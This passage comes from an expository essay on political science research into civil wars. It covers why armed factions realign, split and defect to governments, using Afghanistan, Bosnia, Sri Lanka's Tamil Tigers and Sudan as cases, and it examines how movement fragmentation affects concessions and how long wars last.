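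It is harder to show that these were minimum winning coalitions. From January 1994 three of the four forces were fighting Massoud, which looks like more than enough, yet they failed to take Kabul. Hardly any alliance could count against the theory if failure were taken as evidence that an alliance needed every partner it had. Pischedda wrote that Christia's case studies usually show that a weak member left as its alliance grew, but not that its old ally had become stronger than its new one, or that no smaller winning alliance was possible. Christia conceded that a definitive measure is hard to find and pointed to her figures on relative power for each war.

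The Hazara and Uzbek forces also split. In 1994 a Wahdat faction under Muhammad Akbari broke with Mazari and sided with Massoud. In May 1997 Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek commander whose family had its own base in Faryab province, overthrew Dostum. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, Malik struck a power-sharing deal with the Taliban, who marched into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later he saw that his group would have less power than he had hoped, and his men joined two other ethnic groups to drive the Taliban out in a bloody battle. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, because the Taliban had good reason to promise Malik a large role while they needed him to open the north, but much less reason to give him one once they were inside.

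The Taliban, a mainly Pashtun movement with Pakistani support, had captured Kandahar only in November 1994. Christia argues that constant realignment kept any older group from gaining the upper hand, which allowed the Taliban to persuade many factions to join them. By the time they reached Kabul, their ranks were full of fighters who had once served other factions. She quotes the journalist Dexter Filkins, who compared the war to pickup basketball, where a player never knows whose team he will be on next. By his account, whole gangs of soldiers changed sides, often deciding a battle before it was fought. The Taliban returned to Mazar-i-Sharif in August 1998, and by that autumn they held almost 90 per cent of the country.

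Factions that joined the Taliban because they expected them to win were bandwagoning. In the alliance of October 1996, weaker parties did the opposite and combined against the strongest. Although the Taliban had overrun Hekmatyar's headquarters just south of Kabul in February 1995, Massoud attacked Wahdat the following month, and the alliance took another nineteen months to form. Perhaps the older groups feared one another more than they feared the Taliban until the capital fell. But a theory that allows groups both to join the strongest party and to combine against it needs an independent way to tell when victory looks certain.

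Power does not fully explain the Taliban's history either. In the reviews that McAllister and colleagues collected, Staniland points out that Pakistan had earlier backed Hekmatyar without success, so foreign support alone cannot account for the Taliban's rise. The Taliban also stayed fairly united through setbacks in the mid-1990s that might have split them. He thinks their organisation made the difference. Massoud also kept resisting the Taliban while others joined them or fled.

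### Bosnia, 1992–1995

Bosnia declared independence from Yugoslavia in March 1992. Bosnian Serb forces, who took over much of the Yugoslav army's heavy weaponry in the republic, soon controlled most of the country. The Muslims (or Bosniaks), who dominated the government in Sarajevo, allied with the Bosnian Croats against the Serbs, and in July the presidents of Bosnia and Croatia signed a cooperation agreement.

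The allies were fighting each other in places by October 1992, and in the spring of 1993 they went to war in central Bosnia and around Mostar in Herzegovina. This second war lasted almost a year. In March 1994 the two sides signed the Washington Agreement, which created a joint federation. In 1995 they fought the Serbs together until the Dayton peace agreement that November.

The Muslims also split. Fikret Abdić was a businessman and politician from the Bihać area, a pocket in the north-west that Serb forces had surrounded. In the 1990 elections he had won more votes than Alija Izetbegović, who became head of Bosnia's presidency. In September 1993 Abdić declared an autonomous province around the town of Velika Kladuša. He made agreements with the Serb and Croat leaders, and his followers fought the government's Fifth Corps, which was also mainly Muslim. The Fifth Corps defeated him in August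 1994, but he returned with Serb help later that year. His province collapsed in August 1995, after Croatia had overrun the Serb-held territory next to it.

Abdić's revolt fits Christia's account of splits well. He had a regional base and a prewar rivalry with the leadership, and he broke away when the government was doing badly against both Serbs and Croats. MIT News reports that Christia uses the divisions among Bosnia's Muslims to illustrate how such splits affect a war.

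The alliances fit the theory less well. Pischedda accepts that it explains the first one, since Muslims and Croats joined forces against the Serbs, the strongest party. But by 1993 the Serbs were even stronger, so their two opponents had more reason to stay together. Christia explains the break by regional balances of power. She treats eastern Bosnia, central Bosnia and Herzegovina as separate arenas, and finds that groups in each sided against the locally stronger party. Pischedda replies that she does not say when groups should respond to the local balance and when to the national one. If a researcher can choose the level after seeing the result, the theory will fit almost any pattern. Christia agrees that this needs more work, but insists that relative power was the cause at both levels.

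Pischedda attributes the renewed alliance of 1994 to intense American pressure. This fits the commitment problem, which arises when no one can enforce a bargain, because an outside power can sometimes enforce one. The renewed alliance is not evidence that Croats and Muslims were looking for the smallest alliance that could win.

### Rebels against a functioning state

The wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia were contests among several armed parties, each of which could ally with or fight any of the others, rather than wars between a functioning state and a divided rebel movement. Rabbani's government was one armed faction that happened to hold Kabul. Bosnia's government had international recognition but controlled only part of the country and was weaker than the Serbs.

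The Afghan war of 1978–1989 was different because the rebels faced a government with a regular army and, from December 1979, Soviet troops. According to Staniland's review, Christia built her theory on the wars of the 1990s and tested it on this earlier war, on local alliances within Afghanistan between 1978 and 1998, on Bosnia in 1941–1945 and on a set of 53 wars.

Christia's theory predicts fewer changes of alliance when the government is strong. Suppose a government has a strength of 80 and two rebel groups have 12 and 8. If the smaller group doubles in size, the rebels together still have only 28, and the government would win a pitched battle whichever allies the groups chose. In a war between near-equals, the loss of one city can lead every group to reconsider its alliances. Christia gives Guatemala as an example of a war with a strong government and Lebanon as one with a weak government.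 By her reasoning, the rate of switching in Afghanistan after 1992 or in Bosnia is a poor guide to what rebels do when they face a strong and cohesive enemy.

Pischedda doubts that Christia's theory explains much about guerrillas. They usually start out far too weak to form a winning coalition in her sense, and they hope to wear down the government's will rather than overpower its army. Yet they still form alliances and fight each other. By 1956 France had 400,000 troops in Algeria, while the National Liberation Front (FLN) had 15,000 to 20,000 regular fighters. Even so, the FLN was using some of them to fight a rival independence movement, which it eventually wiped out. Angola's rebels fought among themselves from the beginning of their struggle against Portugal.

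Pischedda suggests that rebels in this position often want to dominate their own camp before they take on the state. Recruits taken from a defeated rival may make them strong enough to threaten the government. Staniland raises a similar problem about the long insurgencies in Burma, north-east India and the southern Philippines, where rebel victory seems so unlikely that concern over how power would be divided afterwards can hardly drive alliances.

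Christia replies that her theory concerns probabilities, so a list of exceptions cannot refute it. The proper test is whether alliances change less often when the government is much stronger than the rebels, and she says her data on 53 wars show that they do. That answers the question of how often rebels switch sides, but not why weak rebels choose the allies and enemies they do.

### Fifty-three wars

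For her wider test, Christia assembled 53 civil wars with more than two warring parties and at least 1,000 battle deaths in total. She chose the high threshold partly because bloodier wars are more likely to involve many groups.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wars with at least one change of alliance | 45 of 53 (85%) |
| Wars with three or more changes | 27 of 53 (51%) |
| Average changes of alliance per year | 0.33 |
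| Average share of the original groups that split | 46% |
| Wars in which no group split | 6 of 53 (11%) |

The rate of 0.33 changes a year gives each war the same weight. Giving long wars more weight lowers it to 0.25, or one change every four years. The table above has seven entries for about five years in Afghanistan, so the Afghan war was probably one of those with a much higher rate than average.

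Christia mainly infers from these figures that identity cannot explain the changes, because ethnic, religious and regional divisions stay more or less the same during a war while alliances change often. This is a strong argument against the idea that identity fixes alliances permanently, but it doesn't rule out a weaker influence. If groups that share an identity are more likely to ally but sometimes fall out, identity will help to predict who allies with whom, though not when alliances will break. High rates of switching also don't show by themselves that shifts in power were responsible. The prediction about strong and weak governments is better evidence for that, because it specifies where alliances should change most.

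The choice of wars is also open to question. Zachariah Mampilly, the third reviewer, pointed out that the 53 wars do not include the twenty-year war between the Sudanese government and southern rebels, although it was full of alliances and splits. He added that most of those splits had little to do with ideology and that Christia's emphasis on power is relevant to them, so including the war might well have helped her case.

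### Do shared beliefs matter after all?

Mampilly and Staniland both accused Christia of attacking a straw man, since hardly any scholar claims that shared identity determines alliances. She replied by listing scholars who, as she reads them, treat ethnic identities as fixed during a war and as determining who cooperates with whom. Later research has more usefully asked whether shared beliefs or ethnicity make an alliance more likely, even if they don't guarantee one.

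Identity may constrain alliances because followers limit what their leaders can get away with. Mampilly was in eastern Sri Lanka when the commander Karuna broke with the Tamil Tigers and sided with the government. Many of his eastern Tamil fighters stayed loyal to the Tigers, others gave up fighting, and the two sides killed each other in gruesome attacks. Christia answered that the break itself fits her theory, because the eastern Tamils had taken heavier casualties than the northerners and had too few places in the leadership. Both may be right. But if fighters desert over an alliance they find shameful, their leader loses some of the strength he hoped to gain, so a calculation of relative power has to take identity into account.

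Pischedda's later book reports a similar result. In its statistical test on civil wars since the end of the Cold War, rebel groups that claimed to represent the same ethnic group were more likely to fight each other, while a shared ideology made no difference. According to a short review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the book provides plenty of support for the window theory, but its case studies and statistics are less well integrated than Pischedda claims. His theory is also about power, since a shift in strength opens a window. But if only power mattered, it should make no difference which population a group recruits from.

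Gade, Gabbay and colleagues (2019) studied how rebel groups in Syria chose their allies. In *Networks of Cooperation*, they point out that most earlier work asked instead why rebels cooperate at all. They cite a count in which 181 of 345 groups (52 per cent) in civil wars between 1946 and 2008 had cooperated with another group while fighting the government. Syria had hundreds of brigades, so a group that wanted an ally could choose among many. The researchers recorded which groups worked together on the ground and compared three possible reasons: relative power, ideology and a common foreign sponsor. They conclude that ideology was a primary driver of alliances.

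This directly challenges Christia, who thinks ideology does little more than justify decisions made for other reasons. But Syria is one war, and its rebels differed in ideology more visibly than most. Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?*, looked for the same pattern in 51 countries between 1946 and 2015. Their dataset has 320 rebel organisations and 665 pairs that were fighting the same government at the same time. For each year, they recorded whether each pair had a formal alliance (a named public commitment), an informal one (joint operations or shared weapons, training and intelligence) or none.

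Rebel groups that form an alliance have to negotiate, give up some independence and answer to supporters who may dislike their partner. In its early days the Moro National Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the Philippines, avoided working with Communist rebels for fear of alienating its own people and its patrons in the Muslim world. These difficulties should be smaller for groups with the same ideological constituency, meaning the social class or religious community they claim to fight for. They should also be smaller for groups with the same ethnic constituency, but Pischedda's window theory holds that such groups have more to fear from each other.

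The results support this. Two groups that were both Marxist, or both Islamist of the same branch, had an average probability of 0.40 of being allied in a given year, compared with 0.24 for other pairs. Shared ethnicity raised the probability by only about 0.07, which was not statistically significant. When Balcells and colleagues separated formal from informal alliances, shared ideology made both more likely, especially formal ones, while shared ethnicity was associated only with informal ones. For example, Palipehutu-FNL and the CNDD, the Hutu groups that had fought each other in Burundi in 1997, cooperated in the field from 1998 to 2002 without forming a formal alliance, and fought again in 2003.

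One worry is that rebels may adjust their beliefs to suit their allies, which is close to Christia's view. The Nigerian group Boko Haram, for example, began tailoring its propaganda to an international jihadist audience while courting the Islamic State. Balcells and colleagues reduce this problem by using broad categories. Boko Haram could change its emphasis within Islamism, but it had been Islamist long before that alliance and could hardly have turned secular to form another. Balcells and colleagues also consider whether governments were deliberately keeping ethnic rebels apart. This explanation is doubtful because alliances between groups of the same ethnicity were, if anything, more likely against stronger governments.

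In their data, groups supported by the same foreign state also allied more often, although shared support had made no difference in Syria. A sponsor might be able to punish a partner that breaks its promises, which no one can do in the alliances Christia describes. Lee Seymour, writing on Sudan, offers a different explanation that emphasises what groups want in the short term, such as help against local rivals, cash or land. He applies it to wars in which the state is weak and ethnic and ideological divisions are shallow, conditions much like those in which Christia expects the most switching.

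Balcells and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether one member of a pair had at least two-thirds of all the rebel fighters. This is only weak evidence against Christia, because a minimum winning coalition depends on the strength of everyone in the war, including the government, and not on whether one rebel group outweighs the rest. Balcells and colleagues treat ideology as shaping calculations about power, not as replacing them.

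Their data cover only alliances between rebels, so they also miss many of the switches that Christia set out to explain. When Dostum left Massoud in January 1994, he broke with the side that held the presidency. Such a dataset can record his new alliance with Hekmatyar but not the break with Massoud. It would also miss the alliance between the Bosnian Croats and the government in Sarajevo.

The number of possible partners probably also explains some of the disagreement. A Syrian brigade could often find an ally that was both useful and like-minded. Bosnia had only three main parties, each with its own religious background and its own plan for the country, so any two that joined forces had to cooperate despite those differences.

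## Why do some rebel factions go over to the government?

A rebel group that defects joins the government it was fighting, and often fights people who were on its own side a few weeks earlier. It sets aside the aim it shared with the rest of the movement, its supporters may call it a traitor, and its safety depends on an army that used to hunt it. Defection is a bigger step than changing allies, after which a group usually goes on fighting the government, or making a separate peace, after which it can simply stop fighting.

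Suppose that 10,000 rebels face 30,000 soldiers, a ratio of three soldiers to each rebel. If 2,000 fighters leave one rebel alliance for another, the ratio stays the same. If they go home, it rises to 3.75, and if they join the government, it rises to 4. Most of that increase comes from the rebels' loss rather than the government's gain. What defectors know may matter more than their numbers, because they can identify former comrades and lead the army to them. In *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, a study of Colombia, Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015) write that states and anti-insurgent militias offer fighters benefits partly to get such information and partly to create the impression that the insurgency is falling apart.

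### Protection from a stronger rival

Staniland (2012) argues in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that ethnic rebels often defect because other rebels are killing them. He calls this "fratricidal flipping". He developed the idea from Iraq, where many Sunni insurgents who had fought American and government troops changed sides after Al-Qaeda in Iraq began killing their leaders. He then examined Kashmir and Sri Lanka, where some groups defected and others did not, drawing partly on his own fieldwork. In Kashmir, Hizbul Mujahideen, the strongest local group, attacked other militants in the early 1990s, and some of those militants later formed pro-Indian militias.

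Staniland concludes that violence among rebels was the main trigger for defection in both wars. Government policy made defection easier but was less important, and deep ideological disagreements mattered surprisingly little.

A worked example shows why an attack by a rival can matter more than a better offer from the state. Suppose a faction values an independent future in the rebellion at 100. While its rivals leave it alone, it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, so staying is worth 80. The government offers money, weapons and local office worth 50, but the faction sees only a 60 per cent chance that the government will keep its word. Joining the government is therefore worth 30, so the faction stays in the rebellion.

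Now a stronger group sets out to destroy the faction, and its chance of surviving alone falls to 20 per cent. Staying is worth only 20, so the faction joins the government even though the government's offer has not improved. It could also surrender to its rival, but if an amnesty would be worth 60 and the faction thinks there is only a one in four chance that the rival will honour it, surrender is worth 15.

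Government policy still matters in the example. If the faction saw only a 30 per cent chance that the government would keep its word, joining would be worth 15, so the faction would fight on alone. Governments can also stir up the rivalry, for example by secretly arming the weaker side, which makes it hard to separate the effects of rebel infighting from those of government policy. A few wars with many defectors also cannot show how often rebels attacked by other rebels flee, disband or die without ever approaching the government.

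### Patronage and local quarrels in Sudan

Some factions defect for reasons other than survival. *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* (Seymour, 2014) describes short-term motives, such as material gain and help in local struggles, in Sudan, where the government in Khartoum fought southern rebels for decades.

The main southern organisation, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), split in 1991 when Riek Machar and other commanders turned against its leader. Bakke and colleagues describe the split as a pivotal moment in the war because it led to widespread and bloody fighting among southerners. Machar's faction called for an independent South, a more radical aim than the SPLM/A's, but took weapons from Khartoum to fight the SPLM/A. Machar signed an agreement with the government in 1997 and rejoined the SPLM/A in 2002. Ideology does not easily explain his defection, since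 Khartoum opposed southern independence.

The two explanations overlap, because a group that wants weapons to use against a local rival may also fear that rival. But they imply different behavior after a group defects. If fear is the main motive, defectors should stay with the government for as long as the rival is dangerous. If they came for money and weapons, they should leave when the supply ends or someone else offers more.

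Factions are also changing sides in Sudan's current war, which began in 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation. ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* describes the defection of two senior RSF commanders, Ali Rizq-Allah and Al-Nour Al-Goba, to the army. Both belong to the Mahamid-Rizeigat, a clan at the core of the RSF's Arab support, so the RSF could lose more than the men they command. These defections are unusual because the RSF grew out of militias that Khartoum had armed against rebels in Darfur, so many of its defectors are returning to a side they once served. TIMEP's *Sudan War* (2025) reports that civilians suffer extreme violence from both sides while warlords switch between them, so a change of allegiance may bring civilians no relief.

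### Pay, weapons and a militia to join

A government needs something to offer rebels if it wants them to defect. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas has studied "ethnic defection", in which people fight for a government against rebels from their own ethnic group. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service for development agencies, he attributes it to the resources each side commands. If he is right, a government with money and troops to spare can recruit even among the people the rebels claim to represent.

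Governments can encourage defection by setting up a militia where defectors can draw pay, keep their weapons and serve alongside people they know. Most earlier research treated such militias as a place to put fighters who had already changed sides. *Militias as a Tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, which covers Iraq and Sudan, argues that governments often create them to encourage defection. That would give government policy a larger role in defection than Staniland does. The order of events could help settle this, because a militia that existed before the first defections can hardly have been just a response to them.

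Money does not persuade all fighters equally. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, which draws on a survey of former combatants in Colombia, finds that those who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to defect overall, but more likely to switch sides or demobilise if their group departed from its principles. Those who had joined for economic reasons were less likely to defect if they had opportunities to loot, and less likely to leave if they had been politically indoctrinated. These results concern individuals, many of whom left alone. A commander who wants to bring a whole faction across must also persuade his fighters to move together.

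### How often armed groups change sides

*Capturing group alignments* (2020) introduces a dataset that tracks the relations of all major armed groups with the state from 1989 to 2007. More than 25 per cent of the groups changed their alignment, although civil war researchers have generally assumed that a group is either for or against the government for as long as it exists.

The 25 per cent figure covers every kind of move between the dataset's three categories, which are groups that fight with the government, groups that fight against it and groups that have no relationship with it. Going directly from the rebel side to the government side is only one of the six possible moves, so the figure is not the share of rebel groups that defected. A pro-government militia that turns against the government also counts.

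Otto (2018), in *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, used data on the same years to ask when groups switch between fighting for and against the government. She expected groups to be more willing to switch when many other groups were on their side and when the state was weak. She expected them to be better able to switch if they had come out of an earlier split, because such groups are more homogeneous and cohesive.

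Cohesion matters because changing sides is dangerous to organise. A fighter who crosses over while his comrades stay behind may be killed by either side, and a commander who sounds out his men about defecting risks betrayal. A group that has already split has probably lost many of the people who would object.

Otto found that both incentives and capacity influence side switching. Her argument about crowding is compatible with Staniland's and Seymour's, since a crowded side has more dangerous rivals and more competitors for rewards. The argument about weak states is plausible even though a weak government has less money and protection to offer, because such a government also needs allies more and has less power to punish its own militias for leaving. A weak state could therefore have more switching in both directions without gaining more defectors than it loses.

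### The Tamil Tigers and their rivals

In the early 1980s the Tigers were one of roughly 37 armed Tamil groups in Sri Lanka, though estimates vary. Richards, in *An Institutional History of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE)*, identifies five as the most significant, all backed by India. The Tigers joined a short-lived coalition with some of the others.

In April and May 1986 the Tigers killed nearly 150 members of the Tamil Eelam Liberation Organization (TELO), including its leader. TELO depended on India for money and ammunition. India had pressed it to accept autonomy instead of independence, and the Tigers thought this undermined their own campaign. In December the Tigers attacked the camps of another group, the EPRLF, killed several hundred of its members and forced it out of Jaffna, the main city of the Tamil north. They also banned a third group and demanded that all remaining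 militants join them. According to one source that Richards cites, the Tigers often massacred fighters who had surrendered on a promise of safety.

A militant who did not trust that promise could leave the country, give up politics or look for protection from the state. Survivors of several groups eventually worked with the army as paramilitaries. This first wave of defections fits Staniland's theory well. The most damaging defection, in 2004, is more complicated, because it began inside the Tigers.

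### Karuna changes sides

Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, known as Colonel Karuna, commanded the Tigers in the eastern districts of Batticaloa and Amparai. War made travel between the north and the east difficult, so he raised his own taxes and largely ran the area himself. A ceasefire with the government in February 2002 reopened the roads, and the northern leadership made the eastern courts, police stations and tax offices report directly to it. Karuna also had a long feud with the Tigers' intelligence chief, Pottu Amman.

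In early March 2004 the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, summoned Karuna north, along with the commander of neighbouring Trincomalee. The other commander went, and the leadership interrogated and replaced him. Karuna suspected a trap and stayed away. On 3 March he declared the eastern Tigers independent of the north. According to the Colombo newspaper Daily Mirror, he complained that none of the Tigers' 32 departments had an eastern head. Mapping Militants, a research project on armed groups, attributes the break partly to his suspicion that he was about to lose his command.

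Between 3,000 and 6,000 fighters broke away with him. The Tigers had about 25,000 in all, but roughly 7,000 were injured or elderly, so he took between a sixth and a third of the able-bodied.

Karuna does not appear to have broken away from the Tigers in order to join the government. Human Rights Watch reported in early 2007 that he had asked to join the ceasefire as a separate party, which would have given him a seat at future peace talks. The Tigers rejected this and demanded that he disarm.

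On 9 April 2004 the Tigers attacked, and within five days they had retaken the east. The journalist D.B.S. Jeyaraj estimates in *Karuna loses Eastern battle but Prabhakaran loses Eelam war* (Daily Mirror, 2024) that 85 to 90 per cent of the attackers also came from Batticaloa. Karuna had justified his revolt partly as a way to spare eastern lives, but easterners were now killing each other. He was also likely to run short of food and ammunition, and the Sri Lankan army showed no sign of blocking further Tiger attacks. He agreed to disband his forces, hand over their weapons and leave the country in return for the Tigers' promise not to harm him or his followers. He sent 3,500 to 4,000 fighters home and drove to a suburb of Colombo with about twenty associates and some of their relatives.

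The deal soon collapsed. The Tigers accused Karuna of killing a senior intelligence officer he was holding prisoner, and began hunting him. They killed several of his deputies who had surrendered in return for guarantees of safety, and attacked fighters who had tried to stay neutral. Jeyaraj writes that this campaign drove Karuna and hundreds of his remaining followers to seek refuge with the state. Military intelligence sheltered them in army camps and later used them against the Tigers.

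If this account is right, a quarrel over power and money caused the split, and fratricide then led the breakaway group to ally with the state. The Tigers could not make a believable offer of amnesty after what they had done in 1986, and the deputies who trusted them in 2004 were killed. But the army's early role is unclear. The defence secretary denied any contact with Karuna, while the army chief admitted maintaining links. If those links predated the split, the prospect of state support may have encouraged it.

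The case also shows that many fighters can drop out between a split and a defection. Karuna's troops came largely from one region and had served together, which should have made it easier for them to move as a group, but thousands went home and only hundreds sought shelter with the army.

### How much did the split contribute to the Tigers' defeat?

Karuna's followers regrouped as the TMVP, which raided the Tigers in the east and killed a senior Tiger officer there in May 2006. By that year Karuna was also supplying the government with intelligence and troops. Full-scale war resumed that summer, and by mid-July 2007 the army controlled both of his old districts, which the TMVP then helped to hold.

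The split's best-documented effect was on recruitment. Before it, the Tigers had about 7,500 fighters from Batticaloa and Amparai. Richards reports that after 2006 their strength in the east never recovered beyond 4,000, partly because they feared new recruits there would be loyal to Karuna. Human Rights Watch suggests that the Tigers' apparent weakness may also have encouraged the army to believe it could gain a lot of territory, or even win. Jeyaraj writes in the Daily Mirror that the split ultimately led to the Tigers' downfall.

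This explains the loss of the east better than the loss of the north. The Tigers repelled five major assaults on their northern territory during 2007, while the east was falling. By then they were fighting a conventional war, with fixed front lines and artillery, and needed a steady supply of ammunition by sea. Between September 2006 and October 2007 the Sri Lankan navy, using Indian and American intelligence, sank eight of their merchant ships. It also reportedly killed almost 1,000 members of their naval wing and destroyed more than 300 of its vessels during the war's last phase. Sri Lankan officers said the resulting weapons shortage turned the war in the government's favor, although they have an interest in stressing their own forces' achievements.

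Politics in Colombo also contributed to the Tigers' defeat. Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidency in November 2005 on a hard-line platform, partly because Prabhakaran called for a Tamil boycott that hurt the more moderate candidate. His government bought more arms and committed itself to destroying the Tigers. From late 2007 the larger and better-equipped army attacked on several fronts at once. In April 2009 more than 1,000 of the Tigers' best remaining infantry tried to break through the army's lines at Anandapuram, but they had too few shells to weaken those lines first, and over 600 reportedly died. Rajapaksa announced the Tigers' defeat on 19 May.

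These causes are partly connected. The split may have weakened the Tigers at sea as well, because they moved people from their naval wing to their ground forces to make up for missing recruits. But help from defectors was not enough to defeat the Tigers by itself. Tamil paramilitaries had worked with the army for years before 2004, and the Tigers had still won major battles, including the capture of the Elephant Pass base in 2000.

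Karuna's break with the Tamil Tigers probably explains much of why the east fell so quickly, but less of the Tigers' defeat in the north. The largest unknown is whether the government would have gone on the offensive in 2006 if the Tigers had still been united.

### What the state has to promise

A faction in Karuna's position needs protection first, and even a willing state may fail to provide it. The Tigers killed some of his top aides in a safe house near Colombo. Defectors also need an income and, if they keep fighting, weapons. Their leaders usually want to keep their commands and to know that the state will not prosecute or abandon them after the war.

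These promises are easiest to believe while the state needs the defectors. The Sri Lankan army needed people who knew the Tigers in the east, but it did not need Karuna in particular. His deputy, known as Pillayan, led the TMVP in the field while Karuna was in Colombo and abroad. According to the Daily Mirror, intelligence officials found Pillayan easier to deal with and helped him take over the organisation.

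Both men nevertheless benefited from the government's victory. The TMVP registered as a political party in 2007, Pillayan became chief minister of the Eastern Province in 2008, and Karuna became a government minister in 2009, all despite allegations that the TMVP had committed serious human rights abuses during the war. In 1957, by contrast, France armed Mohammed Bellounis, a commander in the Algerian movement that the FLN was trying to wipe out. French troops killed him the following year after he fell out with them.

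The state also has to treat a defector better if he can go back to the rebels. When Machar decided that Khartoum was not keeping its agreement with him, he could return to the SPLM/A and take fighters with him. Karuna could not threaten to return to the Tigers, because they would have killed him.

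## Do divided movements get worse terms from the state?

The factions that sided with the government in Sudan and Sri Lanka bargained for themselves. Movements also bargain for the people they claim to represent, over autonomy, language rights or a share of power. Divided movements seem to receive concessions more often than united ones, but they are also more likely to end up at war, and wars with several rebel groups last longer. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common assumption that a divided movement gets less.

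Division can make concessions more likely and a full settlement less likely. A concession is anything the state grants, whether or not the dispute ends. A settlement is an agreement that ends the fighting between the state and at least one group.

### Why division might weaken a movement

Suppose a war costs a government 40, so it would pay up to 40 to end it. A united movement would settle for 30, which leaves room for a deal. The movement then splits into two groups, A and B, either of which can keep the war going alone. If A signs while B fights on, the government saves only 15, so it will pay A at most 15. Once A has stopped fighting, a deal with B saves the remaining 25.

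The last group to sign can therefore ask for more than the first, which gives each group a reason to wait for the other. If both insist on 20, the government can afford to pay them only if it pays both on the same day. The war continues even though there is enough money to satisfy everyone.

In this example the government knows what each group can do, but in practice it often can't tell which groups can deliver peace. The groups may also want such different things that an offer generous enough for all of them would be worse for the state than continuing the war.

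### More concessions, but fewer that end the dispute

Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, examined whether states use a movement's divisions to defeat it or to make deals. The second explanation fits her data better. Divided movements for self-determination received concessions at a much higher rate than unitary ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive them. But concessions to unitary movements appeared to work better at settling the dispute.

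The earlier example can show both results if the demands change. Suppose the united movement wants 50, which is more than the war costs the government, so it gets nothing and the war continues. If the movement is divided, A may care mainly about schools in its own language, which cost the government 10. The government grants them because peace with A saves it 15. The divided movement has then won a concession that the united one could not, although B is still fighting.

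Kathleen Cunningham (2016), in *Understanding fragmentation in conflict and its impact on prospects for peace*, describes how governments often fight a movement and make concessions to it at the same time. Limited concessions, such as control of local services, can satisfy some groups and so weaken the opposition. They also help a government find out which groups will accept nothing short of their full demands. Myanmar's government dealt with its many rebel groups piecemeal, negotiating separate ceasefires.

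A movement can therefore be likely to receive concessions and still get poor terms. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 united movements receive a concession, and 5 of those 10 disputes end. Of 100 divided movements, 30 receive a concession, and 6 of those 30 disputes end. The divided movements are three times as likely to receive a concession, but about equally likely to see their dispute end after one. A state may also split what it would have given a united movement in one large package into several small grants, and a count of concessions would make the small grants look better.

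Division also raises the risk of war. Kathleen Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, used annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that more divided ones were much more likely to enter a civil war and to be in one in any given year. She attributes this to worse commitment and information problems. Divided movements can get more concessions and still fight more, because a concession that satisfies one faction does not stop another from fighting.

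Concessions might instead cause the divisions, but her later work suggests that this is not the main explanation, since the number of organisations tends to fall after a state makes limited concessions. Many stop making claims rather than merging into stronger organisations. A Tuareg front in Niger disbanded this way, as did the Shanti Bahini, which had fought for the peoples of Bangladesh's Chittagong hills. It is harder to rule out that a third factor could explain both the divisions and the concessions, since a large and threatening movement may attract many organisations and also frighten the state into offering something.

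*Costly concessions, internally divided movements, and strategic repression* (2022) finds that the more fragmented a movement is, the more heavily the state represses it. The article argues that a government has more reason to use force when it cannot design an offer that satisfies every faction. The effect is larger where violent militants are active and smaller where one or a few factions dominate. This need not contradict the results on concessions, because a state can reward one faction and arrest members of another, but an analysis of whole movements cannot show whether states do this.

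### Is a little division worse than a lot?

In her doctoral dissertation, *Divided and conquered*, Kathleen Cunningham found a less regular pattern in disputes from 1960 to 2003. Movements with many factions were the most likely to receive autonomy, followed by very cohesive movements. Movements with a moderate number of factions were the least likely to receive it and the most likely to be in conflict with the state.

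This is hard to reconcile with her later articles, in which both concessions and war become more likely as division increases. The difference may be partly because autonomy is a larger concession than a typical one, and she had also collected new data by then. The later results probably deserve more weight, but the dissertation is a reason not to assume that each extra faction has the same effect.

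Divisions within the state matter too. Kathleen Cunningham (2014), in *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination*, concludes that a state is in the best position to accommodate movements for self-determination, and to avoid a civil war, if it is itself moderately divided. A plausible reason is that a ruler who answers to nobody can easily grant autonomy and easily revoke it, so rebels have little reason to trust him. A government in which many parties, courts and chambers can each block a law may never pass one. With a moderate number of divisions, enough people have to agree to make the promise hard to reverse, but few enough that the government can still make it.

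It would be a mistake to apply this finding to movements. Rules usually determine who can block what in a government, but Kathleen Cunningham (2015) writes in a post about her book that competition within a movement is unstructured and factions can act independently. A rebel faction that loses an argument over autonomy can keep fighting instead of going into opposition, as a parliamentary faction could after losing a vote.

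### Veto players and the length of wars

David Cunningham, another political scientist, counts the veto players in civil wars that have already begun. A group is a veto player if it has its own aims, a cohesive organisation and enough military strength to keep fighting alone. Every civil war has at least two, the government and one rebel group. Foreign states can also be veto players if they are deeply involved and want something different from the local parties.

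In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham gives several reasons why more veto players should make wars longer. Fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone. Information problems get worse, especially when groups join or leave the war during the talks. Alliances shift, so groups that agree on one issue may oppose each other on the next. Each party also has a reason to hold out, as A and B did in the example.

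David Cunningham estimates that one additional veto player can reduce the chance that a war ends at any given time by two-thirds, according to the Oxford University Politics Blog. In *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012), he reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

The two figures are reasonably consistent. Suppose a war with two veto players has an 11 per cent chance of ending each year, and each additional veto player cuts that chance by two-thirds.

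| Veto players | Chance of ending each year | Share of wars still going after 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 62% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 85% |

The last share is 3.9 times the first. The 11 per cent is invented, and real wars do not have the same chance of ending every year, but the table shows how the effect of a lower yearly chance accumulates.

Outside peacebuilders have also succeeded less often in multiparty wars. In a 2006 study, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis judged 13 of 27 UN-led missions successful. The Oxford University Politics Blog divides the missions by the number of parties and finds 10 successes in 16 two-party wars but only 3 in 11 multiparty ones. The sample is small. If missions were equally likely to succeed in both kinds of war, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in thirteen.

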